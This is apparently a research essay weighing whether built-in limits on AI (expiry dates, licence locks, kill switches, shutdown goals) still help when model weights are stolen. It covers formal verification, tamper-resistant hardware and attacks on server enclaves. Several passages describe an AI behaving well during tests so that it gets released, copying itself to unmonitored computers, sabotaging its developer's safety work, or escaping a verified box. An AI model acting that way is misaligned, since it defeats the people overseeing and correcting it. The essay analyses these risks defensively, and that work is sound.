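| An unlimited copy is as dangerous as an AI that never had a limit | Thieves with enough computing power to use the copy on a large scale | Thieves with few chips, or limits that delay the thief until the model is out of date |

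### The limit as a target

Some critics think a limit can do harm even if nobody steals the AI. Anything that can stop an AI also gives an attacker a way to stop it, and such an attack does more damage when more people rely on the AI.

Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in late July 2026 to make developers throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). A bill for an "AI emergency button" followed in September. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, argue in the Washington Examiner that such a switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new risks for critical infrastructure (*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). They want regulators to focus instead on rigorous testing,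 security by design and resilience.

The chipmaker NVIDIA argues against kill switches in hardware in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. It also cites the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for itself. Researchers found basic flaws in the system that could have let malicious parties tamper with it.

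NVIDIA sells the chips that these controls would restrict, so it has a commercial reason to oppose them. It objects partly to controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, and a developer could meet that objection by telling customers about the lock. But telling them would not address the risk that one stolen key or faulty component could disable many machines.

Better designs can reduce this risk. Petrie proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each AI chip, so that the lock has no single point of failure, and mentions schemes in which several parties have to authorise a chip's use. Requiring more of those parties to sign makes unauthorised use harder but sabotage easier. If any three of five parties can authorise a chip, a thief needs three of their keys to run it without permission, and a saboteur has to stop three of them from signing to shut it down.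 If all five have to sign, the thief needs all five keys, but the saboteur has to stop only one party.

Automatic erasure has a similar drawback, since an enemy can set it off on purpose. Tegmark and Omohundro concede this but still favour hardware that disables itself, because an attacker gains less if the device stops working. An owner can recover from false alarms by keeping a backup of the erased key elsewhere, but then the backup needs protection from thieves.

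The harm from a false shutdown depends on what the AI does. Shutting down a research model wastes some time, while shutting down a system that runs a hospital could kill people. In both cases, the saboteur has stopped the AI but hasn't gained a copy without limits. The objection therefore shows that limits can do harm, which may sometimes outweigh their benefit, but it doesn't show that they give no safety.

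### Whether limits encourage more dangerous AI

Critics also worry about risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a precaution makes them seem acceptable. A developer that trusts an expiry date might build or release a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous. If a thief then removes the date, the world is worse off than if expiry dates had never been invented. Braun mentioned this as an objection to AI control, and a commenter replied that it applies to other safety strategies too.

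Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present a philosophical version of this idea in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her is a mistake. The argument about AI likewise assumes that a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain. It also assumes that the failure will be worse if AI is more powerful when it happens, and that safety measures delay it until AI is more powerful. If all three assumptions are true, safety measures make the failure worse.

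Cappelen and colleagues doubt the reply that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and because perfect safety requires great precision while doing damage doesn't. But they accept that the argument doesn't apply to many ordinary precautions. Locking a front door, for instance, doesn't help anyone develop more dangerous kinds of burglary. They also accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles on the cliff that a falling climber can grab.

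An expiry date that survives theft would end the thief's use of the model, but one that a thief can easily delete gives little protection. It could even increase the expected harm from theft if it led the developer to build a stronger model. Suppose that without a reliable limit, a developer would build only a weaker model, and a stolen copy would do one unit of harm. With the limit, the developer builds a stronger model, and a stolen copy would do 20 units of harm if the thief removed the limit and none otherwise. If both models are equally likely to be stolen, the limit reduces the expected harm only if the thief has less than a 5% chance of removing it. The threshold is lower if the stronger model attracts more thieves.

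The calculation assumes that a developer with no limit to trust would hold back, and there is little sign of that at present. Companies already build their most capable models without expiry dates or licence locks in the chips, so they can't be going ahead because they trust those limits. Risk compensation seems more likely in decisions that depend on keeping control of a copy, such as whether to install a powerful model on customers' own machines. A developer that would otherwise keep the weights on its own servers might send out thousands of copies because it trusted the lock, giving every customer physical access to one.

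## The view that security against physical attack can be proved

Tegmark and Omohundro share much of the pessimists' view of today's devices. They expect a clever enough attacker to find any weakness engineers leave in a machine, and future AIs to be very clever attackers. But they think mathematical proof could solve the problem. If engineers proved that a machine had no weakness, even a superintelligent AI couldn't break into it, because no AI can do what is provably impossible. They conclude that powerful AI should run only on hardware that comes with such a proof, and that nothing less can guarantee control.

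### Programs that carry their own proofs

The software half of the plan is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. The program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Each step in the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the machine can check the proof before running the program.

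Suppose the specification for the one-year model is that it never answers a question after 31 December. The program reads the clock before each answer and stops if the date has passed. The proof might show that the program always runs this check before answering, and that the check never passes after 31 December. If a thief deletes the check, the proof no longer applies, and no valid proof can show that the altered program meets the specification.

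Proofs are hard to find, since the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof, so an AI they don't trust could write both the program and its proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "provable contract" for the rule that the hardware enforces. The idea comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. A provable contract controls a physical action instead. Before a drone flies, a laboratory machine makes DNA or a chip runs a program, secure hardware checks that certain conditions are met, which might include a valid proof or a regulator's digital signature. An attacker could get around a contract by rewriting it, so "meta-contracts"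 would control changes to the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

Today's AI models don't fit this scheme well. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, and they expect the powerful systems that people deploy under their plan to be mostly ordinary code. Neural networks would discover the knowledge and methods, and AI tools would translate these into code that a machine can check. There is little sign that anyone can do this for a leading model yet. If it worked, a thief who stole the original weights couldn't run them on compliant hardware, because the weights have no proof. But a developer has to train the network first, which means running it unverified. The training machines would need either a proof that nothing dangerous can get out of them or an exemption, which would make them very useful to a thief.

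### Extending the proof to the machine

The proof about the one-year model assumes that the clock is correct. A thief who has the machine could leave the program unchanged and turn back the clock, or alter the chip so that it skips the proof check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also want proofs about the hardware, and they list these among their open research problems.

Such a proof needs a formal model of the device, a description of what the attacker can do, and a definition of what counts as a failure. Cryptographers already specify an adversary's powers and prove, for example, that nobody with those powers can forge a signature without solving a mathematical problem believed to be intractable. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this method to physical objects. They argue that a classical or quantum computation can approximate any physical system. The hard part is bounding the error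 in that approximation and working out what the bound implies for the device's behaviour.

Tamper detection is central to the plan. A device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. Its contract would state which readings count as an attack, when to warn other devices on the network, and when to erase the keys. Devices that erase their keys when they detect tampering (zeroisation) already exist, but engineers choose the sensors to catch the attacks they have thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. The proof would also have to show that the device can erase the keys before a thief can read them.

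The sensors need protection too. An attacker might replace the video from a single camera, so the plan includes comparing several sensors. Someone in the factory might also tamper with the chip before it has any working sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a published attack in which a hidden capacitor charges when the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a backdoor. They suggest protecting the manufacturing process and designing chips so that inspection would reveal tampering.

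If engineers achieved all this, an attacker with enough resources could still destroy a device but could no longer open it.

### Every powerful machine has to comply

Tegmark and Omohundro want the checks in all sufficiently powerful hardware, so that a thief can't use another machine. They compare this to drug regulation, which requires a company to show government experts that a drug is safe before selling it. For AI, the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

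Whether everyone complies is a political question that a mathematical proof can't settle. A state that makes its own chips could leave out the checks, and the chips that people already own don't have them. In the comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), a critique of the whole approach, Omohundro wrote that the chance of a world with tight controls on chips and data centres appeared to have passed, and pointed out that one open-weight model could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi computer.

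That model was small, and the plan only has to cover machines that can run dangerous AI. But as developers make smaller models more capable, more of the machines already in use will be able to run dangerous AI. Omohundro expected society to make the necessary changes only after large-scale AI-powered attacks, and thought the period before all AIs ran on proven infrastructure would be the most dangerous. During that period, the checks would restrict a thief who couldn't get enough chips without them. If 95% of the world's computing power had the checks, the remaining 5% might still run a great many stolen copies.

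### What Gödel's theorem shows

Tegmark and Omohundro infer from Gödel's completeness theorem that a device without a security proof must have a weakness. According to the theorem, a statement that has no proof from a given set of axioms must be false in at least one "model", meaning a structure in which those axioms are true.

If a statement about a device's security has no proof, the device may still be fine, because its description may be incomplete. Suppose the axioms describe a chip, and the statement is that the chip never runs an expired program. If there is no proof, then something that fits the axioms could run an expired program, but it needn't be the actual chip. For example, if the engineers forgot to write down that the clock can't run backwards, the axioms also fit a chip whose clock can. The statement then has no proof, even if the real clock is reliable.

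The argument is better if the description is complete. Because a computer has a finite number of states, checking all of them would in principle produce either a proof or a way to break the rule. This is impractical, because even a 300-bit memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers can often find a much shorter proof by using regularities in the design, but a device could be secure and still have no proof short enough to write down. If there is a weakness, the attacker still has to find it, which may also be hard.

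Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be secure even if nobody has written down the proof. They want the proof because people would otherwise have to rely on evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. That is a good reason to look for proofs, but it doesn't show that attackers will break every device that lacks one.

Even if a proof is found, it shows only that anything matching its axioms is secure, and the real device may not match them. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. Programmers treat each bit of memory as independent, but in densely packed chips, repeated access to some cells can flip bits in nearby ones, and attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof that a program keeps its key secret could assume that bits change only when a program writes to them. The attack would still work against that program, even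 if the proof contained no errors.

### The Mars lander

Dickson's main objection is that a proof doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with a device. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that the software wouldn't fail because of bugs in its own code, but not that the landing would succeed, or even that the software would keep working if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. Nobody was trying to make the lander crash, but a thief who has an AI chip will be looking for whatever the proof left out.

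Dickson also asks how a buyer who has a correct proof about a design would know that a particular machine follows the design and has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson expects checking this to take intensive, continuous physical inspection, and notes that giving inspectors so much access would create new security risks. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer for a lock that regulators want in every powerful chip, since they would need the same assurance for millions of chips.

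Omohundro replied in the comments. Critics of formal verification often cite the halting problem, the result that no program can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design their own systems to be easy to verify. Dickson had also argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would mean simulating a human body for years. Omohundro proposed something much simpler, a DNA machine that makes only sequences with a digital signature from a biosafety authority. This is a good reply, and it helps the case for self-limiting AI, because "the date has not passed" and "the licence has a valid signature" are far easier to specify than "this AI is safe".

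The dispute about physics is harder to resolve. Omohundro argues that known physics covers everything relevant to such devices. The Standard Model of particle physics, together with general relativity, accurately predicts experiments at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. A commenter objected that nobody can calculate how everyday materials behave from those theories alone. Engineers use different approximations for different problems and overbuild to allow for the effects these approximations leave out.

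Omohundro pointed to the world's 5 million bridges, which engineers design with such approximations and which rarely collapse. The commenter replied that the design rules work for people who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could follow them and still build a bad bridge. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and said it therefore needed proofs that cover every action available to a specified class of attacker.

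Much then depends on how engineers specify that class. Omohundro would add any unproved assumptions as axioms, as cryptographers do when they assume that some functions are easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Omohundro acknowledges that a false axiom can undo every guarantee that depends on it, and that quantum computing already undermines some of the assumptions behind public-key cryptography. For a lock in a chip, the axioms would include a description of everything the attacker can do to it. The proof would be precise and much better than an engineer's assurance, but it wouldn't cover a thief who did something the description left out. To cover every physically possible attack, engineers would need a complete physical model of the chip, and neither side of the exchange pointed to one.

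### Guaranteed bounds and layers of defence

Dickson made the same criticisms of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Omohundro and others. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within the world model. Their examples include AI hardware with a provable geofence, time limit or remote kill switch.

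Some readers thought Dickson had misread this paper as aiming for a guaranteed 0% failure rate. One commenter pointed out that a Guaranteed Safe AI specification can allow a small probability of harm, and that the verifier can bound that probability. Dickson replied that advocates differ in how strong a guarantee they expect, and that Tegmark and Omohundro barely mention probability until late in their paper. Dickson's criticism does seem fairer to Tegmark and Omohundro than to Dalrymple and colleagues.

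Estimating the probability of a breach is a more realistic goal for a physical lock than proving that it's secure. Engineers might try to show that a thief with a certain budget has at most a one-in-a-million chance of extracting the key. But the accuracy of that figure would depend on the model used, and the calculation would treat any attack missing from the model as impossible.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a similar point about world models in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that after a proof of this kind, someone must still show that the world model matches reality. Even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too big for current verification tools. Omohundro largely accepts this about large networks, and would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world to check a proof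 for each action the AI proposes. Omohundro also says that proofs about software are enough if the adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels, but that proofs against physical attack go beyond today's common practice. So the prospects for proving security are much better against a remote intruder than against a thief who has the machine.

Hatfield-Dodds still wants formal verification to be part of a "portfolio" of methods. By 2025, some specialists in formal methods for AI security were likewise describing it as one slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that other layers have to cover. A proof can rule out mismatches between a program and its specification, but not mistakes in the specification itself or side channels, which leak secrets through physical effects such as a chip's power use. These specialists think a superintelligent AI could probably escape a formally verified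 box, but they still want to verify important software because it would make a takeover harder.

### An argument that verified safety is impossible

Other critics think the limits of proof are mathematical. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. The argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, under which no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to programs that rewrite themselves, and shows that under certain conditions no algorithm can always decide whether the next change will preserve a safety property.

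Rice's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, while real computers have finite memory. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, although in the worst case it would take an impractical amount of computing. A single algorithm that certifies safety across all possible finite systems remains impossible.

The theorems therefore assume a verifier that has to give the right answer for every program. Tegmark and Omohundro don't need one, because their hardware runs only programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including some harmless ones. Many individual cases are easy even when the general problem is unsolvable. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but it is easy to prove that a program that prints one word and exits will stop.

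Gumbau Mezquita identifies two real drawbacks of proof-carrying code. The AI can't take a safe action if the proof is too complex, and it has to pause for another check whenever it modifies itself. These drawbacks make the AI less useful, but they don't give a thief a way past the lock. The theorems also have no bearing on whether someone can open the chip.

Alfonseca and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument from computability theory, that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never acts unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, disputed popular accounts that treated the result as ruling out complex AI without unintended consequences. It noted that if those accounts were right, there would be little point in funding formal verification.

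### Cheap proofs and incomplete models

The plan also depends on a forecast that AI would make proofs easy to produce. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro noted that it had taken people a "gargantuan effort" to verify even seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

Omohundro also pointed out that AI systems were rapidly getting better at writing proofs for Lean, a program that checks them. An AI that is good at this could plausibly write proofs about operating systems and the logic of chips, where the main obstacle has been the amount of work. One commenter on Dickson's post said that chip designers could formally verify only small parts of their designs, and cited a division circuit that took 7.5 hours of computing to verify. Another replied that designers need to do this computation only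 once and can verify many parts at the same time.

Dickson accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, but had doubts about modelling and specification. Success at proving theorems is weak evidence on those. Mathematicians define the objects their theorems are about, so there is no physical device that might differ from the definition. With a chip, someone has to discover effects like Rowhammer and add them to the model, and a proof checker can't detect that one is missing. AI may also speed up that search, for attackers as much as for designers. Better evidence would be a chip with a published proof of physical security that skilled attackers then tried for years to open without success.

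## The view that limits are worth having without complete security

Some supporters of self-limiting AI would build in the limit even though they accept that a capable thief could remove it. Their case doesn't depend on proof that a chip is secure or a forecast that secure chips are coming. Their arguments are also independent, so if one fails, the others are unaffected.

### Accidents and theft are different dangers

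If a developer's AI gains a dangerous ability and switches itself off, its shutdown goal has worked, even if a thief is running an altered copy elsewhere. Goldstein and Robinson list dangers that the shutdown goal does little to address, such as a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during tests so that its developers will release it, and a spontaneous change in the AI's goals. They still recommend it because it helps with other problems, and theft could be added to the list without changing that recommendation.

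*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise garbles the message, Bob will almost certainly calculate a different number. The checksum is no use against Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. People still use checksums because noise is common and checksums catch the errors it causes.

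The United States also sets separate standards for accidents with nuclear weapons. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Guards, codes and disabling devices protect against theft and unauthorised use, though not every weapon has all of the devices. A weapon that thieves could use would be even more dangerous if a plane crash could also set it off.

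This argument applies better to theft than to subversion. Lin and colleagues call security a prerequisite for safety, since someone who hijacks a self-driving car can crash it, and attackers can target the safety mechanisms themselves. If an intruder deletes the shutdown goal from the developer's own copy, the goal can't serve even its intended purpose.

Limiting a capable AI is also harder than catching random errors with a checksum, because the AI may look for ways round the limit. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, regard AI safety as at least partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. Giving the AI goals that favour obeying its constraints, as Omohundro advises, would reduce this problem.

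Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, includes the model itself among those who might steal its weights, because a model with the wrong goals might copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. An AI that aims at its own shutdown has little reason to do that, so a limit on goals could prevent this kind of theft even if it did nothing to stop human thieves.

### Cost and delay

Security engineers rarely expect to stop every attacker. The US Department of Energy defines "use control" as measures that allow authorised use of a nuclear explosive while "precluding or delaying" unauthorised detonation. The Department of Defense likewise makes delay one of its five aims in nuclear security, because delay gives guards more time to fight off attackers.

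Some existing protections for AI stop most people but not experts. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* reports that everyday users are now far less likely to trick hosted models into unsafe behaviour, but determined attackers with deep technical expertise still can. However, someone who steals the weights can also retrain the model.

Counting attackers can make a limit look better than it is. Suppose 100 groups obtain a model, and 95 of them would each do one unit of harm with it, while the other five would each do 50. A limit that stops only the 95 stops 95% of the attackers but prevents only about 28% of the harm. That may still be worthwhile if the limit has few drawbacks, but the benefit disappears if one of the five publishes an unlocked copy.

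Delay is also less useful for AI than for weapons, because it helps only if somebody uses the time to respond. The US government has plans for recovering a stolen nuclear weapon, but nobody can recall a copied file, and no guards are on their way to the thief's data centre.

One use for the extra time is to prepare the rest of society. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers" as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. A buffer is the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Helen Toner*. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), how well society can protect itself depends on how long dangerous abilities take to reach malicious or irresponsible people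 after the leading developers tell governments about them. Theft is one way those abilities could spread.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the possible preparations into avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For a model that can break into computers, that might mean prosecuting people who use it for break-ins, fixing the software flaws it exploits, and keeping backups so that victims recover quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that governments could pay leading developers to use their advanced models for defence. If a thief needed six months to remove the limit from a model that finds software flaws, the developer could use its own copy in that time to find and fix the same flaws. If nobody fixed them, the limit would only delay the attack by six months.

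A limit can also lose its value without anyone breaking it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues that controls on what AI can do become less feasible as smaller groups become able to train advanced models. Attackers may then not need to steal the model and remove its limit, because they can get an equivalent one without the limit.

### The developer's own copy after a theft

Dan Braun argued that a developer's precautions have no effect on a thief's copy. Commenters replied that the developer still has to use its own copy. Once a dangerous model is public, there is little point in preventing its escape, but the developer still wants honest work from it. Whether or not anyone else has a copy, a model that secretly opposes its developer could put flaws in the company's security software, spoil its safety research, or arrange to run unmonitored inside the company with full permissions.

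One commenter imagined that China steals a model and uses it heavily. China and the original developer agree to slow down and keep their copies from escaping. Meanwhile, the developer uses huge amounts of AI labour to find a more reliable and less resource-intensive way of giving AI the right goals, or builds the case for closer coordination. China wouldn't have to manage its copy especially well as long as the copy didn't escape, and even delaying an escape would help. If precautions took few enough resources and AI progress were slow enough, the developer might finish the most important work before its rivals could train much stronger models.

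The scenario depends on a government that has just stolen a model agreeing to cooperate in restraint. That is possible, but I wouldn't count on it. The same commenter thought the theft of a powerful AI would make matters much worse, especially if several actors stole it, but would not obviously be fatal. One reason is that agreements get harder as more actors hold the AI. Six holders form 15 pairs that must trust each other, compared with one pair for two holders, and any one of the six can spoil the agreement by letting the AI escape.

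### Which limits a thief would keep

The replies persuaded Braun that people would need more precautions than he had assumed to get useful work out of an AI inclined to scheme. If so, anyone who stole such an AI would need those precautions too.

Some limits, such as a sandbox or a goal of shutting down instead of seizing power, protect the holder against an AI that might turn on them. Others, such as a licence check, a geofence or a refusal to help with weapons, restrain what the holder can do. A self-interested thief would want to remove the limits that restrain them but keep the ones that protect them.

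The same limit can protect or restrain its holder, depending on what the holder wants. For example, an AI might be built to shut itself down if it learns to hack. A thief who wants help designing chips may welcome this limit, since an AI that can hack is harder to control, while one who wants to break into banks will try to remove it. An expiry date mainly restrains the holder, but it also protects a holder who might forget that an old copy is still running.

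Banerjee suggests that people might steal a model to train away its safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. They might also run an unreleased model privately to speed up their own AI research, which could help a country that is behind overtake its rivals. Thieves who want a model for research have the strongest reason to keep its protective limits, because a model that sabotages their experiments is worse than no model. But they would have no use for the developer's licence check.

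Even a thief who wants to keep the protection may not manage it. Monitoring an AI takes skilled staff and equipment, which don't come with the weights. The thief may also be in a hurry, or may not believe the AI is dangerous. Training away the refusals could damage the protective goals too, because both are in the same weights. One commenter on Braun's post suggested building AIs from parts that depend on each other, so that a thief would struggle to get full performance without the safety parts, but had no working design.

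If a thief keeps every protective limit, the AI will obey the thief. The limits then reduce the risk that the AI escapes or seizes power, but they don't protect the people the thief intends to harm.

### When a limit lowers or raises the total risk

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose a model without a limit has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, which would do 100 units of harm. The limit prevents 80% of these accidents, which lowers the chance to 2%. There is a 20% chance that someone steals the model, and a 90% chance that the thief then removes the limit. A stolen copy does 150 units of harm without the limit and 50 with it. The developer could also build a weaker model that does half as much harm in every case, with the same probabilities.

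| Choice | Expected harm from accidents | Expected harm from theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, no limit | 10% × 100 = 10 | 20% × 150 = 30 | 40 |
| Stronger model with the limit | 2% × 100 = 2 | 20% × (90% × 150 + 10% × 50) = 28 | 30 |
| Weaker model, no limit | 10% × 50 = 5 | 20% × 75 = 15 | 20 |
| Weaker model with the limit | 2% × 50 = 1 | 20% × (90% × 75 + 10% × 25) = 14 | 15 |

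If the developer is going to build the stronger model anyway, the limit reduces the expected harm from 40 to 30. Most of that reduction comes from preventing accidents, so even if every thief removed the limit, the expected harm would rise only to 32. The pessimist is right that the limit does little about theft in this example, but that does not make it worthless.

The general formula is short. Let *a* be the chance of an accident without the limit, *s* the share of accidents the limit prevents, and *A* the harm an accident does. Let *t* be the chance of theft, *r* the chance that the thief removes the limit, and *U* and *L* the harm from an unlimited and a limited stolen copy. The limit then reduces the expected harm by

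*a* × *s* × *A* + *t* × (1 − *r*) × (*U* − *L*).

Neither part can be negative unless a limited copy does more harm than an unlimited one. So if the model and the other numbers stay the same, the limit can't increase the risk.

A developer that would have built the weaker model without a limit might instead build the stronger one because it trusts the limit. The expected harm would then rise from 20 to 30. This is the risk compensation that critics worry about. With these numbers, the stronger model with the limit is safer than the weaker model without it only if the thief has less than a 40% chance of removing the limit. The best choice in the table is the weaker model with the limit.

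Conitzer similarly asks whether anyone can prove that adding the shutdown safety valve to other safety measures never makes things worse. In general they can't, because an AI that is stronger than its developers intended might turn out to be good for humanity, and the valve would shut it down. A proof would have to assume that people want any AI with worrying abilities shut down. Conitzer adds that a valve could do harm by working late. If society comes to depend on an AI that has never managed to shut itself down, and one day it succeeds, people may suddenly lose something they can't do without. Conitzer also warns that the valve should not give developers "false confidence" that they can safely charge ahead.

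The example also shows why a developer might spend its next million dollars on security rather than on a limit, even if the limit is worth having. Halving the chance of theft would reduce the expected harm of the stronger model without a limit from 40 to 25, which is a bigger reduction than the limit achieves. Doing both would reduce it to 16.

### When one copy could cause an irreversible catastrophe

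The case for imperfect limits is weakest when a single unlimited copy could do irreversible damage on a huge scale. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that people usually get another chance after an ordinary security failure, but may not after a failure involving a superintelligent AI. The goal must therefore be to prevent every successful attack, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker consider unachievable. They also cite earlier work implying that a safety mechanism with no resistance to malevolent people "cannot be considered a functional safety mechanism".

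That demand is reasonable for the whole set of protections around a very dangerous AI, but it is too strict for each part. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also accept that failures of narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, are about as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures. Society can survive some of these failures and learn from them, so even their argument is compatible with imperfect limits on narrow AI.

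Turchin also thinks imperfect protections could contain AI at around human level but not superintelligence, and proposes using powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of no such error in 1,000 uses is about 90%. But a thief has no reason to limit how often they use the AI. If the thief uses a stolen copy 9,000 times, the chance of no disastrous error across all 10,000 uses of the two copies falls to about 37%.

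The limit on the developer's copy also makes less difference as more people steal the AI. Suppose that without a limit, each holder has an independent 10% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The limit reduces the developer's chance to 2%, but every thief removes it. With one thief, the limit reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 19% to about 12%. With five thieves, the reduction is only from about 47% to 42%. The limit still helps, but it wouldn't justify building the AI if the developer expected that many thefts.

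## Whether hardware can withstand someone who has it in their hands

The pessimists' first premise is that an attacker with enough resources can open any device. Engineers were building and breaking tamper-resistant devices long before anyone proposed using them to limit AI, so there is a public record to check the premise against. The secure enclaves in current servers are even weaker than the premise suggests, because university researchers have defeated them with parts costing less than $200. There is much less evidence about devices designed to survive in an attacker's hands.

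### Sealed boxes for people who distrust each other

In *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets*, Anderson (2001) observed that people mostly use tamper-resistant hardware when they distrust one another. A pay-TV company has to leave its master key in the customer's home and doesn't trust the customer not to use it. The Pentagon has a similar problem with nuclear weapons and the commanders who hold them. Anderson also wanted devices that could guarantee that a key had ceased to exist on a certain date, whatever their owners did, and an AI with an expiry date needs almost the same guarantee.

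Early security modules for banks were ordinary computers in steel cases, with a switch that wiped the memory when anyone opened the lid. In the 1980s their weak point was the maintenance engineer, who had to open the case to change the battery and could then get the cryptographic keys. Manufacturers responded by moving the battery outside the sealed part, so that nobody had a legitimate reason to open it.

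IBM went much further with a small computer on a card, later known as the 4758, which Smith and Weingart (1998) describe in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. It went on sale in August 1997 after more than 15 years of work on such devices. Its designers wanted it to run a program safely in the hands of "an adversary with direct physical access". Sensors surround the circuits, and if they detect tampering, the card erases its secret memory almost instantly.

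Smith and Weingart wanted their card to keep secrets, but they also wanted a distant user to be able to tell a genuine, untampered card from a fake. In their example of electronic cash, someone who runs the wallet program on an ordinary computer, but convinces everyone else that it is on a secure card, can add money to the balance at will. A developer who sends a limited AI to a customer has the same problem, because the customer might pass off an ordinary machine as one that enforces the limit.

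In the 1990s, people had good reasons to doubt tamper-resistant hardware. In *Tamper Resistance: a Cautionary Note* (1996), Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn reported that attackers routinely broke smartcards, and that even a processor a government agency had called the most secure generally available was vulnerable. Smith and Weingart noted in 1998 that no device had yet been certified at the highest level of the US government's standard for tamper response.

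By 2001 Anderson thought designers had more or less reached the point where people could trust the hardware, and he said the 4758's tamper protection "appears to" work. This cautious expert opinion is far from proof, but it counts against the claim that every device is easy to break into.

Anderson had become more worried about the commands that such a device accepts. The 4758's standard software had over 100. A bank had once asked Anderson for a special command to help it change customers' account numbers, and ignored the advice to remove it afterwards. About a year and a half later, one of the bank's programmers realised that the command would reveal the managing director's PIN, without anyone touching the hardware. An AI chip with a lock would need commands for renewing licences and changing rules, and a mistake in any of them could let an attacker bypass the lock without breaking the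 chip's seal.

The 4758 was also much easier to seal than an AI server would be. It had a 66 MHz processor and fit on one card. A modern AI chip gives off hundreds of watts of heat, needs fast connections to many other chips, and works with a server processor whose memory sits in separate, replaceable modules.

### Attacks on the enclaves in current servers

Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server chips with some form of secure enclave. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the processor encrypts the program's memory, and that the enclave can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that it ran the code the customer wanted. A developer who rented out a model for one year would rely on the encryption to keep the weights from the machine's owner, and on the attestation to know that the machine enforced the expiry date.

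Several research teams have broken these protections since 2025. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported on another, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Members of that team then extended their work to newer servers, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these attacks on server memory.

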